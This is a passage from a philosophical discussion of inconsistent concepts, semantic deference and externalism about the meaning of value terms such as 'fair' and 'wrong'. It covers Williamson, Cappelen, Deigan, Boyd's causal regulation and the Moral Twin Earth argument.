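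Williamson says that we need these background stories only for practical purposes, because people with nothing in common find it hard to communicate. Rattan and Wikforss object that this conflicts with his own theory of reference. Williamson proposes that words and thoughts refer to whatever maximizes what the thinker knows. In his example, Emanuel looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms many false beliefs about her character that happen to be true of another woman, Elsie. Emanuel is still thinking about Celia, because he can see her and know something about her, even though more of his beliefs would be true if they were about Elsie. But knowledge involves evidence and some degree of coherence, so on this theory too, a person whose beliefs were a complete mess couldn't refer to much. Rattan and Wikforss conclude that Williamson has refuted only the strictest version of the view he attacks.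 Warren also argues that Williamson hasn't shown that there are no links between understanding and acceptance, and rejects his charge that believing in them is dogmatic.

Wikforss's position seems the most plausible for "fair", since people disagree about almost every principle of fairness but not about all of them at once. It makes inconsistency theories harder to defend, because if Ben can understand "fair" by accepting F1 and many other things without accepting F2, then understanding the word does not lead him into a contradiction.

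Step 4 of Williamson's argument isn't quite enough to rule out inconsistent concepts. Suppose that understanding "fair" required accepting at least two of these three claims: that divisions are fair exactly when the shares are equal, exactly when they match contribution, and exactly when they match need. Any two of these conflict when people differ in both contribution and need. For each claim, Williamson could find a competent speaker who rejected it, but everyone who understood the word would still accept principles that can't all be true. However, a theorist who made this reply would have to explain why someone who accepted only one of the claims wouldn't understand "fair", and many people seem to accept only one.

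Wikforss also thinks that Eklund moves too quickly from understanding to meaning. She allows that understanding a word might require accepting a false sentence, but she denies that a falsehood can be part of what the word means. If she is right, even in a town where everyone had to accept F1 and F2 to count as understanding "fair", the inconsistency would be in the requirements for understanding the word, and its meaning could be consistent.

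### What Scharp concedes, and what Cappelen concludes

Scharp escapes Williamson's argument by denying step 1. When he introduced "rable", he first suggested that someone who doesn't believe its two principles doesn't mean rable by the word. He soon replaced this with the entitlement account because, as Eklund quotes him, he wanted us to be able to use inconsistent concepts "without committing ourselves to contradiction". On his present theory, too, a speaker can deny a constitutive principle and keep the concept, as long as she does the extra conversational work, so Peter and Stephen are not a problem for him.

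This is a large concession, because inconsistency theorists and externalists seemed to disagree about whether Ben could give up F2 and still use "fair" with its old meaning. Scharp now agrees with the externalists that he could. The claim that "fair" is inconsistent now means only that people in the town don't expect one another to defend F1 or F2, although the two can't both be true. An externalist can accept this description of the town's conversations and still say that Ben has discovered a mistake about fairness.

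Herman Cappelen draws the opposite conclusion from similar starting points. In *Fixing Language* (2018) he adopts an externalist view on which people can use a word without accepting any particular principle or inferring in accordance with it. So words have no constitutive principles, and therefore no inconsistent constitutive principles. On this view, an inconsistency theorist who calls the concept of fairness inconsistent is describing something that doesn't exist. Cappelen doesn't think a word's meaning can be defective, though something could be wrong with whatever gives the word its meaning.

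The last part of this reasoning is hard to fault, but Scharp would say that a principle can be constitutive even if nobody has to accept it. This reply helps him only if calling a principle constitutive is still a claim about meaning once it is no longer a claim about what speakers must accept. The objections to his conversational test suggest that it may not be.

### Two-sided meanings

Deigan doesn't want to rescue constitutive principles. He thinks that Cappelen could be right about them and that a concept could be inconsistent anyway.

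Cappelen's conclusion does hold for one sort of meaning. Many philosophers treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which the sentence is true. "The split was fair" would then pick out a set of worlds, and the split was fair if the actual world is in that set and not fair otherwise. The actual world can't be both in the set and outside it, so no sentence can be both true and false, whatever anyone believes about fairness.

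Deigan's alternative, which lets "Hans is a boche" be both true and false, gives each sentence two sets of possible facts: its truthmakers, which would make it true, and its falsehoodmakers, which would make it false. For most sentences, only one of the two sets contains actual facts, but the theory allows both to contain them.

We can give "fair" a meaning of this kind by letting the truthmakers of "the split was fair" include the fact that the shares were equal, and its falsehoodmakers include the fact that someone contributed more without getting a larger share. If we ignore everything else that might bear on fairness, we get the following results for four possible ways of paying Ann and Ben.

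| Hours worked (Ann, Ben) | Pounds received (Ann, Ben) | Actual truthmaker? | Actual falsehoodmaker? | "The split was fair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 50, 50 | yes | yes | true and false |
| 2, 2 | 50, 50 | yes | no | true only |
| 3, 1 | 25, 75 | no | yes | false only |
| 3, 1 | 75, 25 | no | no | neither |

On Deigan's account, whatever makes a sentence false makes its negation true. In the first row, the fact about Ann's extra work therefore makes "the split was not fair" true, and the two facts together make the contradiction "the split was fair and not fair" true. In the last row, a division in proportion to hours has neither a truthmaker nor a falsehoodmaker. Deigan calls a concept like this gappy. A realistic meaning for "fair" would need more truthmakers and falsehoodmakers to fill such gaps.

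Nobody has to accept F1 or F2 for any of this, since the meaning could come from the messy interactions Deigan has in mind. Perhaps half the town has only ever called divisions fair because the shares were equal, and the other half has only ever called them unfair because somebody's extra work went unrewarded. Nobody would hold both principles, yet both kinds of fact could become part of the shared word's meaning. When Ben says the split was fair and Ann says it wasn't, they would really be contradicting each other, and each would be saying something true.

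For readers who distrust merely possible facts, a plainer version uses the set of worlds where the sentence is true and the set where it is false. The sentence is inconsistent if the actual world is in both.

So Cappelen's conclusion follows from externalism only if meanings are also one-sided. Deigan has shown that an inconsistent meaning is possible, but he hasn't shown that any value term has one, and he admits that his view leaves more to explain, since something has to determine both sets. The mixed habits of the two halves of the town would fit equally well with the view that "fair" refers to equal division and half the town is wrong about it, so an externalist who holds that view has no reason yet to give it up.

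### Why would it be a defect?

Deigan's puzzle about why such a concept would be defective applies to "fair" too. If the 50–50 split was both fair and not fair, then "fair" lets people state a truth they couldn't state without it, which looks like a reason to keep the word. Dialetheists could accept such cases as new examples of true contradictions.

Deigan thinks inconsistent concepts are defective, but he has trouble explaining why. He doesn't want to rely on their practical effects, because a good belief can also lead to disaster. He prefers to say that there are true contradictions involving such concepts, but that it isn't rational to have the concepts we would need to think them.

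He considers two ways of supporting this. The first is that concepts ought to match the real divisions in the world. Perhaps inconsistent concepts don't, though he admits this is speculation. The second is that concepts ought to help us form an intelligible picture of things, and inconsistent ones may hinder that. But then he would have to say what makes a picture intelligible, and why a few contradictions should make it less so. In the end he calls the whole idea a bet.

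For value terms, the practical answer Deigan sets aside seems better than either of these. Ann wants to know whether Ben should hand over some of his 50 pounds. Someone who tells her that the split was both fair and not fair may be speaking the truth, but hasn't helped her decide. "Rable" has no particular purpose, but people use "fair" to settle what to do with the money, and it serves that purpose badly if both answers are correct. This explains why they might want a better word, but it doesn't show a defect in the meaning of the one they have, which is what Deigan hoped to identify.

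### Has she changed the subject?

The error theorists' argument about "wrong" depended on W1, the principle that if an act is wrong, everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. Mackie and Joyce need W1 to be non-negotiable, so that anyone who denies it is no longer talking about wrongness. Philippa Foot is McGee's counterpart in ethics. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), she argued that a person who cares nothing for morality may have no reason to do what it requires, and so could be a villain without being irrational. She compared moral rules to those of etiquette, and suggested that the feeling that morality binds everyone might come from how strictly people teach it.

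Williamson would say that Foot obviously understood "wrong", and it is hard to disagree. She was a leading moral philosopher, and her critics wrote papers against her view, which would have been pointless if she had been using the word in a new sense. Eklund would ask whether her theory changed how she used the word, and it seems to have changed her usage very little. She could condemn the same acts as her colleagues, differing mainly in what she would say about people who were indifferent to the condemnation.

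Boghossian's test is the most favorable to the error theorist. If W1 still struck Foot as right when she considered it by itself, she could reject it and keep full mastery of "wrong". But if it no longer seemed even slightly plausible to her, we could ask whether she still had the concept, particularly since she partly attributed its appeal to upbringing, as Vanna does in the later stage of Boghossian's story. W1 is, however, a much worse candidate for a constitutive principle than the rule for "and". Children learn that hitting is wrong long before they could consider whether this gives people who don't care a reason not to hit, and some would probably say no if asked.

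Wikforss's view explains why Foot's case differs so much from one in which we would suspect a change of subject. Suppose that someone denied W1, denied that cruelty, theft and betrayal are wrong, and applied "wrong" only to whistling after dark, without explaining why. We would look for another translation of the word. Foot, by contrast, rejected one principle, gave reasons, and agreed with everyone else about nearly all the rest. She later came to believe that morality does give everyone reasons after all, and it is natural to say that she changed her mind about one subject rather than that she switched topics twice.

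So competent speakers don't seem to have to accept W1, and error theorists need another argument for treating it as non-negotiable. Foot may still have been mistaken, since wrongness could require such reasons even if people can understand the word without believing that it does.

Eklund could say that, to whatever extent Foot's use of "wrong" did change, the word kept its meaning because she deferred to everyone who used it in the ordinary way. She could do that while she was in the minority. But if her article had persuaded nearly everyone, few ordinary users would have been left to defer to, and it is hard to believe that persuading them would have changed the word's meaning.

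## What is semantic deference, and does reference depend on it?

Eklund says that people who use a word in unusual ways keep its customary meaning because they defer to other speakers. He assumes, as many externalists do, that deferring can give a word its meaning. But it is easy to confuse deferring about what a word means with believing what better-informed people say, and some externalists now think that reference doesn't depend on deference at all.

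### Trusting people and borrowing their meanings

If you believe your doctor when she says you have arthritis, you are deferring to her epistemically, which means trusting her judgment because she knows more about the subject. This needn't involve language. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, repeats the example of following a silent hunter because she can tell which way the deer went. Semantic deference is using a word to mean whatever certain other people mean by it. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, describe epistemic deference as giving a lot of credence to what experts say about a subject, and semantic deference as wanting your word to refer to whatever the experts use it to refer to.

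An example from François Recanati shows why the difference matters. A student who knows only that synecdoches are figures of speech learns from his teacher that Cicero's prose is full of them. Recanati suggested that the student's word gets its content from the teacher's. But Andrew Woodfield pointed out that the teacher might have the word slightly wrong and use it for metonymies, a wider class. Then the student would be saying that Cicero's prose is full of metonymies. If a linguist told him that Cicero used very few synecdoches, she wouldn't be contradicting him, and if he accepted her correction and began deferring to her instead, he wouldn't have changed his mind.

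That can't be right, since the two of them are obviously discussing the same thing. Thuns adopts a solution from earlier work by Philippe De Brabanter and others. In this solution, the student relied on his teacher only for information about Cicero. For the meaning of "synecdoche", the student, the teacher and the linguist all defer to the whole community of experts in rhetoric.

De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, distinguish three kinds of semantic deference by what speakers take to settle the meaning of a word. For "arthritis", it is a definition that medical experts have adopted. For "game", which has no expert definition, it is the way the whole community uses the word. For "water", it is the nature of the substance itself. Because that nature has to be discovered, they suggest that speakers defer provisionally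 to the scientists who now know most about it, and ultimately to future scientists who will have finished investigating it.

Experts therefore play different roles for "arthritis" and "water". Doctors could agree to define "arthritis" more broadly, and the word would then apply to more ailments. Chemists have to discover what water is rather than decide it, and they may get it wrong.

People don't always agree about which source to defer to. One person might say that a tomato salad is a fruit salad because biologists count tomatoes as fruit, and another might reply that nobody uses "fruit" that way. Sometimes people don't defer at all. Two parents who argue about whether their son is a geek may each rely entirely on their own understanding of the word.

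### Can externalists do without deference?

Cappelen and Deutsch argue that externalists don't need deference to experts or to the community. They begin with Putnam and Burge, who never used the word "deference" in their famous papers. Putnam said that people who can't recognize gold can rely on others who can. Cappelen and Deutsch take this to be about finding out whether something is gold, which is only epistemic deference. Burge stipulated that "arthritis" has a wider meaning in his imaginary community, and it makes no difference to his argument that doctors gave it that meaning.

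They make the same point with a name. Max knows only that Alfred is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. Suppose Alfred's parents had instead named his identical twin "Alfred", and the twin had got the job. Max could have had the same experiences and said the same words, but he would have been talking about the twin. So what Max is talking about depends on other people, none of whom is an expert on anything relevant.

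Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, read Putnam and Burge differently. They say Putnam appeals to his disposition to defer to experts to help explain how his word "elm" refers to elms, and Burge appeals to his patient's readiness to accept correction to help justify saying that the patient has beliefs about arthritis. So the absence of the word "deference" doesn't settle what Putnam and Burge thought. But readiness to accept correction could be good evidence of what a person's word means without being what gives it that meaning.

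Cappelen and Deutsch also ask who the experts on "arthritis" are. The person who knows most about the disease might speak only Mandarin, and it is hard to see how she could determine the meaning of an English word she has never heard. A linguist might be an expert on the word but know nothing about the disease. That leaves people who know both, such as ordinary English-speaking doctors. But a leading specialist could have a gap in her English and think, like Burge's patient, that "arthritis" covers ailments outside the joints. We could exclude her by counting only doctors who use the word correctly, but then correct use can't be defined by how the experts use it.

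This is a strong argument against letting individual experts fix the meaning, but a weaker one against De Brabanter and Leclercq's view, on which the meaning comes from a definition that one confused specialist can't change. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that all the leading experts might use a Latin term and be careless with "arthritis". That is possible, but if English-speaking doctors all used "arthritis" carelessly for long enough, its meaning would probably change, and we would have something like Burge's imaginary community.

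Their other arguments follow the pattern of Kripke's Gödel example. Cappelen and Deutsch describe speakers who are ignorant or mistaken about deference:

- Someone thinks that religious gurus, not doctors, are the experts on arthritis, and defers to them.
- Someone knows who the experts are but thinks that deferring just means saying "yes" to whatever they say.
- Someone thinks that experts are cogs in a machinery of oppression, and refuses to defer to them.

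All three can still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis. Sometimes there is nobody to defer to. There are no experts on tallness, but people talk about it without difficulty. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, everyone else could still have referred to quotation.

Kripke did require another kind of deference, an intention to keep using a name for the same person. Cappelen and Deutsch imagine an anarchist who asks his neighbor about the noise at night and learns that a newborn called Alpha keeps waking up. The anarchist has read Kripke and has trained himself never to form the required intention, because he wants to mean whatever he likes. But when he says he wishes Alpha wouldn't scream so much, he is plainly talking about the baby.

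The anarchist shows that reference doesn't require a conscious intention to conform, but he may still defer in his behavior. Suppose the neighbor explains that he misheard, and that Alpha is the cat and the baby is called Beth. If the anarchist then complains about Beth, he is treating names just as everyone else does. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that they can stipulate that he avoids whatever behavior we identify with deference and compensates in some other way. But if that other behavior keeps his use of "Alpha" in line with his neighbors', we could call it deference too. If it doesn't, it is less obvious that he means what they mean.

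Kripke introduced the requirement partly to explain why someone who names an aardvark "Napoleon" isn't referring to the emperor. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that an intention to rename something might break the link with earlier speakers even if nobody needs a special intention to preserve it. They add that the best-known example of a change in reference involved no refusal to defer. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and it became the name of the island because Marco Polo and others misunderstood how local people used it.

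Deferring to someone also isn't enough to share that person's meaning. Suppose that Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, and Max wants to mean by "dog" whatever Bob means. When Max says "I own a dog", he is still saying that he owns a dog, even if Bob knows more about both animals than Max does. The example is convincing for deference to one eccentric speaker, but it leaves open whether deferring to the whole community is enough, since the speaker then wants the word to mean what it already means in the language.

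Cappelen and Deutsch call their view pure externalism: speakers share a meaning because causal and historical connections link their uses of a word. They don't think anyone can state exactly which connections are necessary and sufficient. De Brabanter and Leclercq hold nearly the opposite view, though they are not replying to Cappelen and Deutsch. They think externalism is a consequence of deference, because speakers who defer show that they don't think the meanings of their words are up to them.

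Cappelen and Deutsch seem to be right that an individual speaker can do without deference, but it is harder to believe that a whole community could. A language can survive a few speakers who never defer. If no one ever adjusted their use of any word to anyone else's, however, speakers would soon stop sharing meanings, and the language probably would not survive.

### If everybody defers

Suppose Ann means by "fair" whatever Ben means by it, and Ben means whatever Ann means. They would mean the same thing if the word referred to equal division for both of them, but also if it referred to proportional division, or even to happening on a Tuesday. Nothing determines which of these the word refers to, and adding more people to the circle doesn't help if they only defer too.

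Philosophers call this the grounding problem. Recanati concluded that any chain of deference has to end with someone who uses the word without deferring. Woodfield gives the example of a sect whose members believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened". Each member assumes that somebody else understands the phrase, but nobody does, not even the guru. So when they say that Lennon is alpha-enlightened, nothing would make their claim true or false.

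Circles of deference are not always empty. Woodfield also describes scientists who work together on a disease and defer to each other for different reasons. One may know the symptoms, for example, and another the cause. None of them uses the name of the disease without deferring, so strictly speaking they violate Recanati's requirement, but each contributes something besides deference. We can therefore weaken the requirement to allow everyone to defer, provided that someone also contributes something else.

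"Fair" easily meets this weaker condition, because people in the town contribute many opinions about it, including F1 and F2. Still, the grounding problem limits what deference can explain. Deference can pass a meaning from one speaker to another, but the meaning has to come from somewhere else, such as principles people accept, examples they point to, or a connection with something in the world.

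### Deference as one more principle

Some philosophers think that Putnam and Burge's examples are compatible with explaining reference by what goes on inside the speaker. Schroeter and Schroeter describe the strategy. If Burge's patient accepts that he was wrong as soon as the doctor corrects him, then he must already have been using "arthritis" according to a principle like this:

- D: Arthritis is whatever the medical experts in my community call "arthritis".

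The patient has the same disposition to follow D in both of Burge's communities. If doctors apply "arthritis" only to inflammation of the joints, then under D his word refers only to that, and his claim to have arthritis in his thigh is false. If they apply it more widely, his word has a wider reference and the same claim is true. So the reference depends on how doctors use the word, but only because he is disposed to follow D.

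Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, defend a general form of this idea that doesn't require anyone to write down a principle like D. As Schroeter and Schroeter explain it, we imagine giving a speaker a complete description of a way the world might turn out to be, including how other people talk. The description doesn't use the word "arthritis". We then ask her which things are arthritis if the description is correct, and let her reason perfectly for as long as she likes. For each such description, her answer determines what her word refers to if that description is correct.

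This view could reconcile externalism with the idea that meaning depends on what people are disposed to accept. A person could understand "fair" without accepting F1 or F2 if she were disposed to accept something like "what is fair is whatever those who know about fairness call 'fair'". The view is also hard to refute by counterexample. If we conclude on reflection that someone in a thought experiment is talking about arthritis, Chalmers and Jackson can say that this conclusion shows our own dispositions.

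Some theorists who explain meaning by use may not be entitled to appeal to deference in this way. Devitt (2011), in *Deference and the Use Theory*, argues that such an appeal is inconsistent with Paul Horwich's theory, on which a word's meaning depends on how speakers use it.

Schroeter and Schroeter's main reply is that deferential principles make it harder for people to share concepts. If people share a concept only when the same principles fix its reference, then Putnam and a tree expert don't share a concept of elms, because his principle mentions experts and hers doesn't. Putnam's concept will also change whenever he revises his views about whom to trust. Even two people who defer to the same botanists have different concepts if they would trust different people in some imaginary society. Their words may still refer to the same trees, but only because of whom they happen to defer to.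 Schroeter and Schroeter think that a direct contradiction between two people requires a stronger guarantee that they are talking about the same thing.

They also doubt that principles like D describe how people understand each other. Suppose the patient's guru tells him, "Doctors are not experts on arthritis." He may think this is absurd, but he immediately understands it as a claim about arthritis, without first checking that he and the guru would defer to the same people in every possible situation. And he could come to agree with the guru, because opinions about whom to trust can be wrong, just as opinions about arthritis can. If D fixed what he meant by "arthritis," he could hardly give up D without changing what he meant by the word.

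The grounding problem arises here too. For D to work, the experts need a principle of their own that doesn't mention the patient or anyone else who defers to them. But Schroeter and Schroeter point out that even the best experts are usually willing to take other people's use of a word into account.

They don't present these objections as decisive, and Chalmers and Jackson can answer some of them, for example by saying that the patient's real disposition is much subtler than D and allows for learning that doctors are frauds. But the subtler a person's dispositions are, the less likely it is that anyone else's match them exactly. It also isn't clear that dispositions determine reference. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, a speaker who knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly would agree with externalists about what her word refers to. That could be because her dispositions determine its reference,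 or because someone who knows all the facts can tell what other speakers and the world have made it refer to.

The objection about sharing concepts is especially serious for value terms. Most people trust doctors about arthritis, but they disagree about whom to trust on moral questions nearly as much as they disagree about what is right. If "wrong" meant "what the moral authorities call wrong", a devout Catholic and a secular utilitarian would have different authorities in mind, so they might not be disagreeing even when one called an act wrong and the other denied it.

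### Moral experts and ordinary usage

We can tell whether people defer semantically or only epistemically to a source by asking whether they would still think the question was open if they knew exactly what the source says. Once Burge's patient knows that doctors define arthritis as an inflammation of the joints, he doesn't wonder whether they are right that it can't occur in the thigh. If he did, it would be because he thought of "arthritis" more the way chemists think of "water", as a word for something whose nature doctors are still trying to discover.

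Friend and Ludlow's *Disagreement and Deference* (2003) discusses deference to moral experts through an imaginary tutorial. A student called Harvey says that deference has to be earned. In his view, we defer to Socrates about the meaning of "justice" because he defeats all his rivals in argument, not because he has a Greek letter tattooed on his head. His professor objects that Socrates is arguing about what justice is, not about what the word means. Harvey answers that externalists don't sharply distinguish these questions.

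Harvey is right that anyone who finds out what water is has also found out what "water" refers to. But this makes Socrates like a chemist, who discovers what a word refers to, and unlike the doctors whose definition of "arthritis" gives the word its meaning. If we accept Socrates' account of justice because of his arguments, our deference to him is epistemic, since we should give up the account when someone finds a mistake in those arguments.

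Even people who seem to treat a moral authority as infallible may be deferring only epistemically. Members of a strict sect may call an act wrong whenever their leader does. If you asked them why, most would probably say that he knows what is wrong, perhaps because God tells him, and few would say that they simply define "wrong" as whatever he calls wrong.

Official definitions are a better case for semantic deference. De Brabanter and Leclercq consider two people who disagree about whether a man subjected to waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, was tortured. One relies on a United Nations definition that covers any act inflicting severe suffering to obtain information or to punish. The other cites a 2002 US Department of Justice definition that requires pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or lasting damage to an important bodily function. De Brabanter and Leclercq interpret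 the two people as agreeing that experts define "torture" but disagreeing about which experts have that authority.

Two lawyers might well argue like that, but many people who reject the narrower definition think that it gets torture wrong, and would probably think so even if every government adopted it. In De Brabanter and Leclercq's discussion of "rape", a similar speaker is told that a sexual assault wasn't rape because the law requires penetration. She answers that lawyers should pay attention to our growing understanding of what rape is. She treats the legal definition as an opinion that could be mistaken.

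Harvey makes a similar point about "vegetable". In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables, which made them subject to import taxes, but nobody thinks the ruling settled the matter for cooks and botanists. He concludes that experts have to show that their authority extends to the conversation in question. It is hard to think of a conversation about what is "wrong" in which anyone's authority would be enough.

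Ordinary usage may seem a more promising source, since everyone learns "wrong" from other people. Community usage does settle something about meaning. A foreigner who thought that "unfair" meant "noisy" would accept correction at once, without asking whether English speakers had good reasons for their usage. Harvey says that children automatically learn only a skeleton of what "good" and "bad" mean, and have to defer to others to fill in the rest. Perhaps deference does settle the skeleton, for example that "wrong" is a word for criticizing acts rather than describing their speed.

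Common usage doesn't seem to settle which acts are wrong. If everyone else in Ann and Ben's town says it is fair to pay servants almost nothing, a reformer can agree that this is what they call "fair" and still say they are all mistaken, without misusing the word. De Brabanter and Leclercq describe a different kind of argument, in which a British man is in his underpants and his American partner tells him to put his pants on. Once the two know how people in each country use "pants", they have nothing left to discover about whether he is wearing any.

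So people like Foot can depend on their community for part of what "wrong" means and still reject a principle that everyone else in it accepts. Eklund may be right that deference explains why unusual speakers are using the same word as everyone else. But it doesn't follow that the majority's principles about wrongness are true, or that the majority's use determines exactly which acts the word applies to.

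### Tradition and future agreement

A historical tradition could give "fair" its reference without anyone treating the tradition as an authority. Schroeter and Schroeter call their version of this idea the connectedness model. When Ann remembers what she thought about fairness yesterday, she doesn't need to check that the memory is about the same thing as her present thoughts. When Ben says the split was fair, she immediately hears him as talking about that same thing. Such links connect Ann's thoughts over time, and connect her and Ben to each other and to earlier speakers.

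On this model, we interpret the whole linked tradition rather than each speaker separately. Every use of "fair" in the tradition normally has the same reference. What the word refers to can depend on what people in the tradition have believed, what has caused them to use it, which purposes it has served, and which interpretation makes the best sense of them.

Ann can believe that her ancestors were wrong about nearly every question of fairness. She may treat their opinions as evidence, often poor evidence. But by using the word "fairness" she has joined their tradition, so her word normally has the same reference as theirs. This fits well with Cappelen and Deutsch's pure externalism, because she doesn't have to accept any particular principle, including one about whom to trust.

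The model explains how Ann and Ben can contradict each other while accepting different principles, but it doesn't settle which of them is right. Schroeter and Schroeter say of words in general that linked uses normally share whatever content the tradition gives them, which might be none. The town's tradition includes F1, F2 and every quarrel about them. An interpreter would still have to decide whether equal division, proportional division or something else fits that tradition best, although a long history would provide more evidence than Ann and Ben's opinions alone.

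The default can also fail, as it did when the reference of "Madagascar" changed. And the model implies that people on a distant planet who have never had contact with us can't share our concept of fairness, even if they argue about dividing things exactly as we do. Schroeter and Schroeter admit that this is counterintuitive, but accept it because the view that people must share principles to share a concept also has counterintuitive results. For example, that view implies that Putnam and the botanist have different concepts of elms.

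Other philosophers consider deference to future experts. Thuns calls words like "justice" and "democracy" polemical, because present experts disagree too much about them for deference to give the words a definite meaning. Yet the experts argue as though there were one right answer. Thuns considers the idea that people who use these words defer to an ideal future community that has finished the argument. The idea comes from Charles Peirce, who connected reality with the opinion investigators would finally reach if they continued long enough. On this view, Ann and Ben would already mean by "fair" whatever that community would mean by it, although neither knows what that is.

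In Friend and Ludlow's dialogue, another student objects that people who haven't been born can't earn our deference. The professor suggests that we could rely on institutions such as universities to train them properly. That is a fair answer for biologists, but people who disagree about morality also tend to disagree about which institutions teach it well.

A deeper problem is that future speakers may never agree. Schroeter and Schroeter mention the skeptical view that we have no good empirical reason to expect even people who had reflected perfectly to agree. If sharing a meaning depended on such agreement, Ann and Ben could also find it very hard to know whether they mean the same thing now.

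Thuns ultimately rejects the appeal to ideal future speakers. He grants that we would probably adopt a better way of using a word if we could see one, but he denies that this better use already determines what we mean. Suppose that fishermen long ago had applied "whale" to some very large fish as well as to whales. We would say today that those fish were never whales. Thuns thinks they could just as well have been whales in the fishermen's sense until biologists changed what the word applies to. "Reptile" developed differently. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to other reptiles, but most people still don't call birds reptiles. If usage can develop in either direction, the direction it took doesn't show that the word had that meaning all along. Thuns concludes that many words may be less determinate than they seem to their users.

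Future agreement about fairness also seems more like evidence than what settles the meaning. If a reliable prophet told Ann that in a thousand years everyone would call splits like hers fair, she would want to know why. People might have found excellent reasons, or they might have grown up under a government that punished anyone who complained about sharing equally. She would have much reason to change her mind only in the first case.

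We could avoid this by stipulating that the future community reasons perfectly and makes no mistakes about fairness. Ann would then have no reason to doubt its verdict, but only because we have assumed that it gets fairness right. De Brabanter and Leclercq accept something similar about "water", since they treat the final scientists as standing in for the nature of water. But chemists have a liquid to investigate. Future moral experts could stand in for something in the same way only if "fair" and "wrong" are connected with something in the world that they could discover.

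## Can the world fix the reference of moral terms as it does for "water"?

Richard Boyd thinks that "good" gets its reference from the world in much the way "water" does. If he is right, people can talk about goodness even when everyone accepts false principles about it, and they don't need an authority to tell them what the word means.

### Causal regulation

Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, quote Boyd's 1988 definition, on which a term refers to a property if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. For example, people who mistake brass for gold lose money, so buyers learn to test what they buy, and what people say about gold slowly comes to fit the metal better.

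Boyd suggests that "good" refers to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including love, friendship, health, control over one's own life, physical recreation, and the enjoyment of art and ideas. He calls the cluster homeostatic, roughly because its members tend to support one another, as friendship supports health. Whether "good" refers to this cluster is partly an empirical question. It does if the cluster has regulated how people use the word, and Boyd thinks this shows in how ideas about the good have changed as people learned more about human needs and potential. McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, points out that the same causal connection would explain both how people can talk about goodness and how they can know anything about it.

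In Ann and Ben's town, we can call a division workable if it leaves the people involved willing to work together again. People who call unworkable divisions fair, and divide things accordingly, soon run out of partners and tend to revise their views. Over the years, what the townspeople say about fairness becomes truer of workable divisions. On Boyd's theory, "fair" would then refer to workability, although nobody has ever defined it that way.

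Ann and Ben could hold conflicting principles and still mean the same thing. F1 and F2 could both be false, since some equal splits drive people away, and some people happily share equally after doing most of the work. So causal regulation allows the whole town to be wrong about the principles that matter most to it, provided its opinions are getting closer to the truth. Under the best-fit rule, by contrast, workability would have scored at most 1, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

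Critics often complain that several properties could fit Boyd's definition equally well. For example, most workable divisions also win the neighbors' approval and get gardens cleared quickly. According to Schroeter and Schroeter, critics find causal theories too vague to determine which of these properties a term refers to, and the problem seems worse for moral terms, where indeterminacy is less acceptable than in scientific ones. If Ann and Ben's split has some of these properties but not others, nothing settles whether it was fair.

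### Could a theory of reference settle the quarrel?

Suppose researchers found that workability, and nothing else, regulates the use of "fair". They could apparently answer a moral question without doing any moral philosophy:

1. "Fair" refers to whatever property regulates its use in the way Boyd describes.
2. Workability regulates its use in that way.
3. So "the split was fair" is true if and only if the split was workable.
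4. So the split was fair if and only if it was workable.

Hambly and Yeo argue that nobody could come to know what is fair in this way, even with good reasons to believe Boyd's theory. People are firmly disposed not to accept that a descriptive property matters morally until they have checked, for example by thinking about particular cases. A theory of reference should respect that disposition, along with the rest of what speakers think and do, but the argument leaves out the check.

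Hambly and Yeo also think the argument assumes some of what it is meant to establish. Philosophers test a theory of reference partly by asking whether it classifies things correctly, so they would accept Boyd's theory of "fair" only if it counted the right divisions as fair. Hambly and Yeo compare this to a zoo visitor who sees animals that look like zebras and concludes that they aren't painted mules. She can't learn this just by looking, because she had to assume it before she could take the animals for zebras. Their last objection is that our judgments about particular divisions support or undermine the conclusion directly, so the theory of reference adds nothing.

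The zebra comparison is convincing, but Boyd can accept it. His theory could correctly explain how "fair" refers even if Ann and Ben still have to find out about fairness by arguing about cases. The comparison also gives an inconsistency theorist little help, because a question that nobody can settle by studying reference may still have an answer.

### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons think that causal regulation gives the wrong account of what moral terms refer to, whatever it does for "water". They ask us to imagine Moral Twin Earth, a planet very like ours, whose inhabitants have words that look and sound like our moral words. They use these words as we do, to judge acts and people, to praise and blame, and to decide what to do. The difference lies in the properties that regulate the words. In McPherson's version, the maximization of happiness regulates "good" on Earth,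 while on Moral Twin Earth the regulating property is the maximization of happiness within absolute limits, such as a ban on breaking promises. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that a moral term refers to whatever natural property regulates its use.
2. Different properties regulate "good" on the two planets.
3. So "good" refers to different properties on the two planets, and the two words differ in meaning.
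4. Someone from Earth says that breaking a certain promise would be good, because it would maximize happiness. Her twin says that it would not be good.
5. If step 3 is right, both of them could be speaking the truth, and their dispute is only verbal.
6. But they seem to be really disagreeing about what is good.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Putnam's original story gives the opposite result. On Twin Earth, "water" refers to XYZ. If I say that my glass is full of water and my double there says that it isn't, we are plausibly talking past each other.

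McPherson takes a sharper variant of the case from James Dreier, in which people on Moral Twin Earth have two words. They use the first exactly as we use "good" when they deliberate and criticize, but a different property regulates it. The second applies to just the things that regulate our "good", but plays no part in their decisions. Most of us would translate the first word as "good", which suggests that a moral word's practical role matters more to its meaning than the property that regulates it.

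Horgan and Timmons use the argument to support non-cognitivism, and they run a similar one against Jackson and Pettit's moral functionalism. They imagine that "wrong" has the same practical role on both planets, but slightly different properties best fit the two folk moralities. Moral functionalism then implies that the two peoples mean different things by "wrong" and don't really disagree. So explaining reference by shared principles isn't automatically better than explaining it by causes.

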